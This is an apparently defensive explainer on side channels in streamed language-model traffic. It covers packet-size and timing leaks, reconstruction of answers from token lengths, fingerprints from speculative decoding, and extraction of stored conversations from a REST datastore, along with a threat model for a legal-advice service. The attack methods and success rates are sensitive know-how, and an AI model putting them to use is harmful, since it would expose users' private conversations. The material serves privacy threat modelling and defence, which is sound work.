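# Designing language-model systems with side channels in mind: threat modelling for API users and providers

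## What encryption leaves visible when a language model answers

Most people who use a language model reach it over the internet, on servers that belong to the organisation running the model (the provider). Some type into a chat page, while others, called API users, write software that calls the model through an application programming interface (API). In both cases encryption protects the words in transit, but it does not hide that an exchange is taking place, when it starts and stops, or how many bytes pass in each direction. If somebody can use this metadata to work out part of the text, it becomes a side channel, which is a way of learning protected content from what can be observed as a system runs.

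Older side-channel research mostly concerned hardware, such as a chip whose power consumption varied with its secret key. With language models, the sizes of messages and the delays between them reveal information. The server usually sends an answer in dozens or hundreds of small pieces, so a single answer exposes many sizes and delays.

### Tokens and streaming

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples: in "I have an itchy rash" every word is one token, while "tokenize" splits into "token" and "ize". A space usually belongs to the token that follows it, while a comma or full stop is usually its own token. The large vendors publish their tokenizers, the programs that split the text, so anyone can check which tokens a sentence contains and how long each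 one is.

The model produces its answer one token at a time. From the prompt *P* and the tokens it has already produced, it computes a probability for each possible next token, *p*(*r*ᵢ | *P*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁). The software picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again. In the basic version of this method, a 300-token answer takes about 300 rounds, which causes a noticeable wait on a large model.

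By default, OpenAI's server generates the entire output while the user waits, then returns it in a single response, according to the company's guide for API users, *Streaming responses*. An API user who sets `stream=true` gets the text as the model produces it, which is called streaming. People like streaming because they can start reading straight away.

Streaming over the web commonly uses server-sent events, a format in which the server keeps one response open and writes short messages into it. A message contains "data:" followed by a small structured object that holds the new piece of text, then a blank line. An example in the OpenAI guide shows the start of a joke arriving as "Why", " don't", " scientists", " trust", " atoms". Each piece is about a word long, and the rest of the message barely changes from one message to the next.

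### What TLS hides and what it does not

Nearly all of this traffic is encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the server proves its identity and the two sides agree on keys. TLS then splits the data into units called records and encrypts each one separately. An observer, meaning someone who can record the traffic on a link but cannot change it, sees the records pass but cannot read their contents.

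Rescorla, in *RFC 9846*, the current specification of TLS 1.3, is frank about the limits: "TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits". Every encrypted record starts with a readable header, and the header gives the length of what follows. That length is a plain sum of the content, any padding (meaningless bytes that the sender may add), one byte for the content type, and whatever the cipher itself adds. Without padding, the sum comes down to a relation that McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a study of how far packet sizes and timing give away a conversation's subject, write as

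size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + *C*

where *C* is a constant. Two qualifications apply. Some ciphers work in fixed blocks of, say, 16 bytes and round the length up, which blurs it a little; the common modern ones, AES-GCM and ChaCha20, take any number of bytes and do not round. And Microsoft, where McDonald and Bar Or did their research, notes that the relation leaves compression out of account.

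An observer can see these sizes without breaking the cipher, and longer keys or a newer algorithm would not change them. Rescorla lists traffic analysis among the protocol's known properties and says that observers can analyse the length and timing of encrypted packets. He adds that this is easiest when only a few messages are possible, as with a video service that has a fixed catalogue, but works to some extent in harder cases too. TLS 1.3 lets senders pad their records but does not require it. Most of the AI services whose traffic Weiss and colleagues examined in early 2024 added no padding.

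This matters for a streamed answer only if the pieces of text stay separate as they cross the network. The standard does not guarantee that, because it allows an application's data to be split over several records or merged into one. But sending each piece immediately gets the words on the screen sooner, so each piece tends to travel in its own record, and each record in its own packet. One exception was OpenAI's API, which Weiss and colleagues found was sending GPT-4's tokens in pairs at the time of their study.

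Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* has a worked case. Cloudflare runs network infrastructure and also hosts language models. Its engineers asked a hosted Llama 2 model to "tell me something about portugal", with streaming on, and looked at the resulting packets. The first packet was 95 bytes long and carried the piece "Port". The second was 93 bytes long and carried "ug". Taking away the letters gives

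95 − 4 = 91 and 93 − 2 = 91.

The constant 91 bytes are network headers, encryption overhead and the wrapping around the text. An observer who knows this figure can subtract it from the size of every later packet to get the length of each piece of text. Even without it, an observer can tell that the second piece is two letters shorter than the first. In plain English text, each letter takes one byte. Accented letters and most other scripts take more, so byte counts are a less reliable guide to letter counts there. If a service resends the whole answer so far with each new token, an observer can still get the new token's length from the growth between one message and the next.

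Knowing the lengths is not enough to recover the words. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter noun in the first gap and a five-letter noun in the second. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so there are nearly 800,000 ways to fill the gaps. An attacker needs more information to choose among them, such as what the previous sentence was about or which stock phrases the model often uses.

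### What one exchange exposes

A trace is an observer's record of an exchange. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) write it as *F* = {(*t*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ)}, where *t*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ are the time, size and direction of packet *i*. Together with the addresses needed for delivery, a trace of one streamed answer contains the following.

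- The server's network address and often its name. The client's opening message normally names the server in readable form, which is enough to show that somebody is using a particular provider. The IETF's *RFC 9849* defines an extension, Encrypted Client Hello, that hides the name; the standard dates only from March 2026, and the network address stays visible even with it.
- The size of the request, which grows with the prompt and anything attached to it.
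- The first-token latency, that is, the delay between the request and the first piece of the answer.
- The size of each piece.
- The gaps between pieces. These vary with the load on the server and the state of the network, but also with the text, since some of the techniques that providers use to speed up generation work better on predictable passages.
- The total size and duration of the answer, which together give a fair idea of how many tokens it had.

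Pouryousef and colleagues discarded the addresses and kept only packet times, sizes and directions. From these they computed 176 statistics for each trace, including rates, idle periods and the shape of bursts (unbroken runs of packets in the same direction). Of these, 168 varied enough to be worth keeping.

### From websites to language models

This concern predates language models. Researchers on website fingerprinting showed that packet sizes and timing can identify which page somebody is visiting over an encrypted connection, even through Tor, a network built to hide that information. They first used hand-picked features, then neural networks that learn from the raw packet sequence. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that later work in the field found that laboratory results may not carry over to real traffic. The same limitation applies to much of the research on language models.

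A second line of work targeted the text itself. Weiss and colleagues trace it from CRIME, a 2012 attack that exploited compression to recover parts of encrypted web traffic, to the 2015 Bicycle attack, which found a password's length by subtracting the known overhead from the size of a login request, as in the "Port" example. In 2017 researchers detected specific keywords in encrypted search queries. In 2019 another attack reconstructed whole queries, which was possible because search sites' autocomplete sent one packet for each character typed.

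In 2024, four separate studies described side channels in language models too. Weiss and colleagues used token lengths, and Carlini and Nasr used the uneven pace of accelerated generation. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used the total number of tokens in an answer. Zheng and colleagues used the time a server saves when it has stored part of an earlier customer's prompt.

### How to read the success rates

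Studies of such attacks report their results in several measures, and the same attack can look devastating in one and useless in another.

Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier (a program that sorts traces into categories) gets right. It means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing. When Pouryousef and colleagues sorted traces into six equally common kinds of prompt, such as summarising or writing code, their classifier was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Every trace in that test belonged to one of the six kinds, and the classifier had been trained on examples of all of them.

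An observer looking for one subject in a stream of unrelated conversations has a harder job, and three other quantities describe it better. Recall is the share of the conversations on the subject that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are on the subject. The base rate is the share of all conversations that concern the subject in the first place. If *r* is the recall, *b* the base rate and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags by mistake), then

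precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the conversations on a subject and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table shows its results on a test set where half the conversations are on the subject, and on a million conversations where one in 10,000 is on the subject.

| | Balanced test set | One in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
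| On the subject | 1,000 | 100 |
| Rightly flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 9,999 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.9% |

Both columns describe the same classifier. Its accuracy is higher in the second, but more than 99 of every 100 flags there point at the wrong conversation. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show a similar effect with twenty cases in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. When the positives fall from ten to five, accuracy stays at 0.6 but precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33. If one conversation in 10,000 is on the target subject, the classifier in the table would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 11,000 for half of its flags to be right. Microsoft also chose one in 10,000 for its surveillance scenario, but the actual rate depends on the subject and on whose traffic the observer can see.

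Most classifiers give each trace a score, and the observer chooses how high a score must be to flag the trace. Raising this threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes it in one number. A perfect classifier scores 1. The chance level is the share of positives in the test data, *P*/(*P* + *N*), where *P* is the number of cases on the subject and *N* is the number of other cases. Saito and Rehmsmeier give chance levels of 0.5 for balanced data and 0.09 for one positive to ten negatives.

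*Whisper Leak* reports its headline results as area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), on which random guessing scores the share of traces that are on the target subject. For each model, McDonald and Bar Or collected up to 10,000 traces on the target subject and 11,716 on other things, so guessing would score about 46%, close to the 50% they give as the chance level. If only one trace in 10,000 were on the target subject, guessing would score 0.01%, and any classifier that raises false alarms would score lower than it did on the nearly balanced data.

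## Who is watching, from where, and what they want to learn

Before choosing defences, a designer has to work out who could be watching and what they could do with what they learn. Engineers call this threat modelling. An internet provider that screens millions of customers for one subject needs a very low false-alarm rate, but somebody watching a single household may get by with a rough guess. MDN's *Privacy threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, distinguishes security threat modelling, which protects systems and data from attackers, from privacy threat modelling, which looks for risks to the people who use an application. Metadata mostly calls for privacy threat modelling, because an observer can record traffic for years without breaking into anything.

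A threat model for metadata states what needs protecting, who the observer is, where on the network they are, which channel they use (such as packet sizes or delays), what they already know, and what harm could follow. The fact that a conversation took place can need protecting as well as its text. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) includes this fact among the things an observer may want to know, and notes that monitoring messages to or from a domestic abuse shelter can put people in physical danger.

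People at home use an imaginary legal-advice website to ask questions, many of which are about divorce or abuse by a partner. The website's server adds instructions to each question and sends the result to a commercial model through an API. The answer streams back to the server, which forwards each piece to the user's browser as it arrives. The answer therefore crosses two links, and few observers can record both. The upstream link connects the server to the model provider, and the downstream link connects the server to the user.

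### Who can see what

The nearest observers are on the same Wi-Fi as the user. In a café, this may be a stranger. At home, it is more likely to be the person who set up the router, who can tell devices apart and usually knows whose phone is whose. If the user is asking a language model about abuse, that person may be the abuser.

Outside the home, the internet provider carries all the household's traffic. It usually cannot tell the devices apart, but it knows the subscriber's name and address. States can demand these records or collect traffic themselves. *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* (Barnes, Schneier and colleagues, 2015) notes that many jurisdictions require internet providers to identify the holder of an IP address, case by case, for law enforcement. Drawing on documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, it adds that Tempora, a system run by the British agency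 GCHQ, appeared to have access to about 1,500 major cables passing through the UK. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) lists undersea cables, Wi-Fi access points and internet providers' routers as places where somebody could record a person's exchanges with a model.

Other companies may stand between an application and the model. Some only forward packets and see about as much as an internet provider does. Others must decrypt the request to do their job, so they can read the prompt without a side channel. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how companies can find AI software that their staff use without approval, lists several such intermediaries: aggregators, which resell many providers' models through one API; gateways, which sit between an application and a provider; and relays, which offer a provider's API under a different domain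 name.

A co-tenant is another customer whose requests run on the same serving system. Co-tenants can send requests and time the replies, but they can't see the user's packets. The timing may reveal that somebody else recently sent a similar prompt.

A malicious user with an ordinary account on the application can't see anyone else's traffic, but can practise on their own conversations. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who sends questions to the target application and stores each conversation with its trace. Its example is a curious coworker who uses the same application and sets up monitoring on a public network. Carlini and Nasr, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, found that an active adversary, who does more than listen, could recover phone or credit card numbers from messages on open-source systems.

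The model provider can read both the question and the answer. It normally sees the address of the website's server, not the user's, so it may know what a user asked without knowing who the user is, unless the question contains a name.

### What padding cannot cure

Cooper and colleagues argue that privacy analysis has to question the assumption, common in security analysis, that the two ends of a connection are trustworthy, because the parties entitled to receive data can also store it, pass it on, use it for something else or lose it in a break-in. Barnes and colleagues call any participant who supplies information to an attacker a collaborator, even if it does so unwittingly, for instance because someone hacked its server. An attacker with a collaborator can obtain conversations from before the attack began, whereas a network observer has only what they recorded at the time.

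One way to tell a side channel from ordinary disclosure is to ask whether the information would still be exposed if every packet had the same size and left at a fixed interval. The provider's logs would still be readable, as would the browser history on a shared laptop and a copy of the question that a tracking script on the page had sent to an advertising company. Padding doesn't prevent these disclosures, but keeping less data, limiting who can open it and removing the script can help.

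The server's address would still be visible in the same thought experiment. Barnes and colleagues distinguish observation, reading information directly from the traffic, from inference, working it out by analysis. Anybody on the path can observe that a home connected to a certain server. They would have to infer that the conversation was about custody of a child, and padding can make that inference harder.

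### What an observer may want to learn

The Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* describes LINDDUN, a framework from KU Leuven in Belgium, as by far the best known of its kind. The name stands for seven threats: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Spain's data protection authority, AEPD, calls LINDDUN robust and mature but has found drawbacks. AEPD also says that a threat model does not replace a data protection impact assessment.

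Detecting, linking, identifying and data disclosure matter most for metadata. Detecting means learning something from the existence of data without reading it. The Open University gives the example of a login page that greets a known email address with "welcome back", which tells anybody who types the address in that its owner has an account. With language models, an observer may have any of these aims:

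- Finding out that somebody uses a model at all. The server's name or address is often enough, but not always. Canale and Soulis point out that the connection may go to an aggregator, to a relay with an innocuous name, or to a content-delivery network (a company whose servers pass on traffic for many unrelated websites). Even their detector, which runs on the user's own computer, could recognise a provider behind a shared network for only one to five minutes, until the computer forgot the name it had looked up.
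- Finding out which model. This seldom hurts anybody in itself, but it helps the observer collect matching traces. Zhang and colleagues assume that their attacker already knows.
- Finding out the topic. "Legal question" is a topic, and so is "severability", the contract clause on what happens if part of the contract is void. Zhang and colleagues aimed for distinctions as fine as that.
- Recovering the words. Zhang and colleagues set the goal at a reconstruction with at least 50% semantic similarity to the original, so a "recovered" conversation may have the gist right and the details wrong. For a person planning to leave a violent partner, the gist could be bad enough.
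- Identifying the task of an agent, which is a program that lets a model choose and carry out actions. The ten kinds of task that Pouryousef and colleagues tried to tell apart included contract analysis, clinical reasoning and bug fixing.
- Finding out who is asking. Here the observer starts from the traffic and looks for the person, or links many exchanges by the same person into a profile.

The aims build on one another. An observer who knows that a certain person contacted a divorce service has already learned a lot before analysing any packet sizes.

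### Six conditions for harm

LINDDUN finds threats that are possible in theory. *Question 2*, from the US standards agency NIST, applied it to the handling of genetic data and added a second step to check that somebody could carry out the threats in practice. For side channels in metadata, that check consists of six conditions, all of which must hold for the observer to get a correct and usable answer about a person. Each condition can also seem to fail when it actually holds.

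1. The observer can record the link. A model that runs on the user's own laptop removes the link altogether. A private cable between two data centres seems nearly as safe, but Barnes and colleagues recount that the US National Security Agency tapped such cables, used by companies such as Google and Yahoo, in a programme called MUSCULAR. The traffic on them was unencrypted, so the agency could read it. Encryption would have hidden the content and left the sizes and times.

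2. The observer can single out the exchange and find where it starts and ends. Pouryousef and colleagues assume this, and in their experiments they cut up the recordings with the help of logged start and end times, which a real observer would not have. On the upstream link of a busy service, the answers to many users overlap and may even share a connection. At three in the morning, however, the same service may be answering one person. That person needs time to read each answer before asking the next question, and the pauses mark the boundaries.

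3. The observer has labelled traces that resemble the target's. A classifier trained on one set-up does worse on another. When Pouryousef and colleagues wrapped their prompts in additional instructions, as many applications do, their classifier for recognising models fell from 93.2% accuracy to 69.5%, with 10% for guessing. An internal tool that outsiders cannot sign up for might therefore look safe. But the coworker in Zhang and colleagues' example has a login and can collect traces from the real application, instructions included. Zhang and colleagues themselves gathered 10,000 samples for each of two datasets, one medical and one legal, which is within reach of a patient attacker with a script. For a public website, anybody can do the same.

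4. The signal survives noise and defences. Congestion on the network disturbs the timing, and padding disturbs the sizes. It is tempting to cross this condition off once a provider has switched padding on. McDonald and Bar Or tested one such system and found that padding lowered their classifier's score (the area under the precision-recall curve) only from 97.5% to 92.9%. They suspect that the timing and the running total of bytes still gave the topic away. Even so, they judged that the attack was probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques.

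5. The flags are reliable at the real base rate. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate is nearly useless at a base rate of one in 10,000, but that is a rate for general traffic. If one in five conversations on the legal-advice site concerns abuse, the same classifier has a precision of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.008), or about 96%. The observer gets this improvement simply by looking at one website's visitors.

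Repeated conversations can have a similar effect. Suppose one user in 10,000 has three conversations about the subject and all the others have three about something else. If the observer flags only people whose three conversations all set off the classifier, and its errors are independent, precision rises from 0.9% to 98.6%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone whose harmless questions resemble the subject once will probably set off the classifier again. McDonald and Bar Or expect repeated observation to help an attacker but did not test this.

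6. The observer can tie the exchange to a person. On the upstream link every request comes from the website's server, which hides the users among each other. A home connection seems to offer a little of the same protection, since several people share one public address. Cooper and colleagues call the people whom an observer cannot tell apart an anonymity set, and stress that it depends on what the observer knows. To the internet provider, a couple sharing a connection is a set of two. To one of the couple, the other is the only candidate. Outsiders can narrow a set down as well: Barnes and colleagues describe how two addresses that contact the same mail service and the same favourite websites at similar times of day may belong to one person.

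An observer can also do harm by being wrong. Cooper and colleagues warn that false information can damage a reputation just as true information can, and that surveillance can make people targets for further investigation. A police force willing to question a hundred people to find one does not need reliable flags, so low precision protects people only from observers who would suffer for their own mistakes.

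### The threat table for the legal-advice service

NIST's analysts listed each flow in their system with its source and destination. In the first flow, a clerk hands a biological sample to a technician. If people know that the technician studies a particular disease, the delivery alone can link the sample to that disease. Similarly, a browser's connection to a divorce website can reveal its user's interest in divorce.

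The table applies this approach to the legal-advice service. The "Position" column shows which flow each party can reach, and the last column lists the LINDDUN threats and the harm.

| Party | Position | What the party can see | What the party already knows or can find out | Threat and harm to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household member who runs the router | Downstream link, inside the home | Which device contacted the site, when, and the trace of each answer | Whose device it is; what is going on at home | Detecting, data disclosure: confrontation, violence, a failed attempt to leave |
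| Stranger on the same Wi-Fi | Downstream link, within radio range | Much the same, if the stranger can capture the signal | Usually little about the user | Detecting, identifying: embarrassment, blackmail |
| Internet provider | Downstream link, outside the home | The site's address and the traces for the whole household | The subscriber's name and address | Linking, identifying: profiling, records handed to police |
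| State with access to cables | Either link, or both | Traces of many users; matching times on the two links | Subscriber records, other intercepted traffic | Linking, identifying: investigation, pressure on the user |
| Network operator near the server | Upstream link | The model provider's address and the traces of all users' answers, mixed together | That the server belongs to a legal-advice service | Data disclosure: the subjects people ask about, seldom with a name |
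| Co-tenant | The shared serving system | The delay before replies to the co-tenant's own requests | A guess at the service's standard instructions | Data disclosure: parts of other customers' prompts |
| Malicious user | An account on the website | The service's answers to the attacker's own questions, with their traces | Possibly the victim and the victim's network | None directly; gives an observer on the downstream link the labelled traces |
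| Model provider | The receiving end of the upstream link | The full text of questions and answers | Names and places that users type in | Data disclosure: logs leaked, misused or demanded by a court; ordinary disclosure, not a side channel |

A household member is the most dangerous observer for somebody who asks about abuse, and needs the least analysis. This observer has only one person to suspect and may already be suspicious, so the base rate is high and there is practically no anonymity set. If the website's name contains the word "divorce" and the router logs the names of visited sites, the observer does not need a classifier, and padding the answers would do little for the user. Padding could help much more on a site with a neutral name that also advises on rent, wills and employment, where the name shows only that somebody had a legal question and the trace may show which kind.

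The operator near the server has the opposite problem. It records all users' traces but cannot easily separate them, and it sees no home addresses. Cooperation with observers near the users could change that. Barnes and colleagues assume that the large-scale attackers in their threat model share information. A piece of an answer that crosses the upstream link appears on a user's downstream link moments later, so cooperating observers could match the two by timing.

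## What packet sizes and timing reveal about a conversation

A trace of a streamed answer contains three clues to its text: the length of each token, the number of tokens that arrive together, and the delays between arrivals. They come from different parts of a provider's system, so a provider can remove one and leave the others. Researchers measured most of the success rates below in 2024 and 2025, and several providers have changed their services since.

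### Token lengths

An observer who knows only the token lengths has far too many possible sentences to choose from. Weiss and colleagues treated the choice as a translation problem and trained language models to translate lists of token lengths into English.

Their program first discarded packets that carried no text and rejoined messages that the network had split. It converted the remaining sizes into a list of token lengths and divided the list into approximate sentences. One language model then generated a guess at the opening sentence, and another did the same for each later sentence, using the guess for the previous sentence as context. The program ran each model several times per sentence and kept the version with the highest confidence score.

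Weiss and colleagues trained their model on the first answers from about 570,000 published conversations with GPT-4 Turbo and held back 10,000 answers for testing. The model trained on these answers, which came from the assistant under attack, recovered the gist of 54.5% of opening sentences, compared with 5% for one trained on ordinary web text. Assistants reuse openings such as "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for", and when they decline a request they usually mention its subject.

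Weiss and colleagues counted a reconstruction as capturing the "gist" of the original if the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.5. Cosine similarity measures closeness in meaning and runs from −1 to 1. One answer began "Alcohol consumption can have a harmful effect on liver function". The reconstruction had "sleep patterns" instead of "liver function" and scored 0.66. An observer would have learned that the conversation was about alcohol and health, but would have got the health problem wrong.

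| Quality of the reconstruction | Opening sentences | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5 | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Similarity above 0.9 | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Identical, letter for letter | 13.8% | 0.3% |

As the table shows, the attack in the preprint reconstructed 29% of opening sentences and found the topic of 55%. People often quote these figures, or the 27% and 53% in the version that Weiss and colleagues published at a conference, as rates for whole answers. An opening sentence can be enough to reveal what a conversation is about. One test answer started with the legal considerations for couples thinking about divorce, and the reconstruction got all but two words right.

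The success rate on recorded traffic depended on how the service grouped its tokens. At quiet times it was 53% for the custom assistants in OpenAI's marketplace, 41% for Microsoft's Copilot and 38% for ChatGPT in a browser. It fell to 17.7% on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. Weiss and colleagues trained their attack only on GPT-4's answers, so the Copilot result shows that an observer can train an attack on one assistant and use it against another.

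### Groups of accepted guesses

A large model spends most of its time producing tokens one by one. Speculative decoding saves some of that time. A faster method guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single round and keeps those before the first wrong one. Checking several tokens takes little longer than producing one, so the answer is typically generated two to five times as fast.

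The more predictable the text, the longer the runs of correct guesses. If the server sends the tokens from each round together, packet sizes roughly follow the number of correct guesses, and the sequence of sizes becomes a fingerprint of the answer. Padding every token to the same length would not remove this fingerprint, because a packet with four tokens would still be larger than a packet with one.

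To test such fingerprints, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, imagined a medical chatbot that answers a fixed set of 50 questions. They recorded each question up to 30 times, trained a classifier on the packet sizes, and tested it on five new answers to each question. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. They repeated the test at several settings of temperature, which controls how much chance goes into the choice of each token. At a high temperature, the same question gets more varied answers.

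| Scheme | Where the guesses come from | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 | Best accuracy on rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of existing text | 100% | 99.6% | 40% |
| BiLD | A smaller language model | 95.2% | 63.6% | 20% |
| LADE | Word sequences the model has already produced | 91.6% | 61.2% | 18.8% |
| EAGLE | The large model's own internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% | – |

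The two middle columns show accuracy when the observer has recorded the exact question in advance. That may be realistic for a chatbot with a menu of standard questions, but not for the legal-advice service, where people describe their situation in their own words. When Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase the test questions, accuracy dropped to the values in the last column.

They also trained a classifier on questions about 50 common diseases that GPT-4o had listed, without including the test questions in any form. They counted an answer as right if it named a disease with similar symptoms. By this looser standard, the classifier was right 23% to 36% of the time, depending on the scheme and the temperature, compared with 6% for guessing. So the group sizes carry information about the subject, but much less than you would conclude from the figures near 100%.

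The classifier can distinguish questions that have the same form but different subjects. When Wei and colleagues tested it on 50 questions that all began "What are the symptoms of", its accuracy was 90.8% for LADE, 95.2% for BiLD and 99.6% for REST.

Speculative decoding can also expose other people's text. REST takes its guesses from a store that might contain earlier customers' conversations, so any run of tokens that arrives as a group must be in the store. Acting as a malicious user, Wei and colleagues asked for text likely to match the store, then for continuations of whatever matched. They extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 published conversations. A provider can prevent this by putting only public text in the store.

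Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) also found input-dependent packet sizes and delays from speculative decoding, and used them to attack commercial services.

### Delays between packets

The same speed-ups affect timing, even when each token is sent in its own packet. Carlini and Nasr point out in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) that classic timing attacks on computer chips have to detect differences of microseconds. A language model can take a fraction of a second to produce one token, so its delays are easy to measure across a network.

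The researchers first tested a simple case, in which a user asks for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers, and the observer has to tell which. The observer was nearly always right on openly available versions of five speed-up methods. They then simulated longer conversations about either medical symptoms or programming. After about ten messages, their classifier picked the right topic in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 50% for guessing. It was less accurate after one message because each further answer adds evidence.

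Commercial models became more exposed to timing attacks as their providers made them faster. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 took as long on easy requests, such as counting to 100, as on hard ones, such as writing a short program. Later preview versions were about 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast. Carlini and Nasr found that their attack worked better on each new release.

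Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at first seemed to resist the attack, which was 60% accurate on the two number requests. The server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the delays between packets no longer matched the delays between tokens. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so Carlini and Nasr could count the tokens from the packet's size and correct the timing, which raised the accuracy to 100%. Grouping tokens to hide either timing or size may fail if the other signal reveals the grouping.

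On ChatGPT's website, where the traffic was noisier, the attack used packet sizes as well as delays. From a single answer, the classifier told medical from programming questions 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. It identified which of ten languages an answer was in 49% of the time for GPT-4 and 48% for GPT-4o, and German, Russian and Chinese were the easiest to identify. These results are clearly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time for the topic and 10% for the language, but an observer would still be wrong about many individual conversations. The topic test also used only 40 different questions, drawn from two very different subjects.

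How long such a classifier stays useful depends on the provider. Carlini and Nasr trained on one day's traffic and repeated the attack for a month. It kept working on the two Claude models they tried. On GPT-4 Turbo it slowly got worse, and on GPT-3.5 it was no better than guessing after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An observer of a service that changes often has to keep collecting labelled traces. Canale and Soulis also list requirements and limits of traffic analysis, including the need for a recording point on the path, the need to train separate classifiers for each agent and provider, and answers that are only probable.

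Congestion also makes timing less reliable. Wei and colleagues compared timing with packet size on a server more than 1,500 miles from the client, running vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. At temperature 0.3, packet sizes identified 77.6% of the 50 questions and timing identified 14.4%. Under simulated heavy load, timing fell to 6.4%, while packet sizes stayed at 77.6%. The packet-size result under load is probably optimistic, because the server sent each token separately and Wei and colleagues rebuilt the groups by joining packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of one another. Delays on a busy server could disrupt that grouping.

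Carlini and Nasr's active attack overcomes noise by repeating measurements. Suppose a company supplies the template into which an application inserts a user's private text, but cannot see the text or the answers. If the company can make the application send the same text many times with different additions, it can time every answer and combine the results, turning a weak signal into a strong one. The attacker needs some control over the prompt, which an internet provider or a stranger on the Wi-Fi does not have.

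### Recognising one topic among many

An observer can screen traffic for one subject without knowing the words or the exact question. McDonald and Bar Or studied this case on 28 commercially available models, with the legality of money laundering as the target subject. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is money laundering illegal?" and "Do you get in trouble for laundering money?", and sent each version to every model 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no two requests were identical and stored answers could not distort the timing. They set the temperature to 1.0.

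They trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted records:

- LightGBM, which builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.
- An LSTM, a neural network that reads the record sizes and delays in sequence.
- DistilBERT, a small language model. McDonald and Bar Or sorted sizes and delays into 50 ranges each and gave every range its own "word", so that a trace became a sort of sentence.

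No classifier was best on every model. On Llama 4 Scout, hosted by Groq, DistilBERT scored 97.6%, while the LSTM scored no more than 70%. A provider that tests its own traffic with only one classifier could miss a leak that another would find.

For each trial, McDonald and Bar Or held out 20 of the 100 versions of the question for testing. They report the median area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) over five trials. They write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their table shows that 13 reached 98% and 17 exceeded 97%. The selection below uses the best classifier for each set of clues. The last three columns give their projections for traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the subject.

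| Model and host | AUPRC, sizes only | AUPRC, delays only | AUPRC, both | Projected precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 98.9% | 64.6% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
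| GPT-4o (Microsoft) | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.9% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For most of the highly exposed models, packet sizes alone revealed nearly as much as sizes and timing together. Sizes still revealed a surprising amount on several APIs a year after Carlini and Nasr wrote, in 2024, that every affected service had fixed the token-length leak found by Weiss and colleagues. Where sizes were less informative, as with Claude 3 Haiku, delays contributed more, and using both worked better than using either alone.

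McDonald and Bar Or collected a larger set of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers. All three classifiers improved with more training data, and DistilBERT improved the most. An observer with more time or money to collect data could therefore do better than the table suggests.

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made no statistically significant difference on the same model. Wei and colleagues saw accuracy fall steeply for three of their four schemes as the temperature rose, but they were trying to recognise particular questions from traces of earlier answers, and a higher temperature changes the answers. Answers to a hundred versions of one question vary even at temperature 0, so the classifier has to rely on what they have in common. API users therefore can't rely on a higher temperature to hide the subject.

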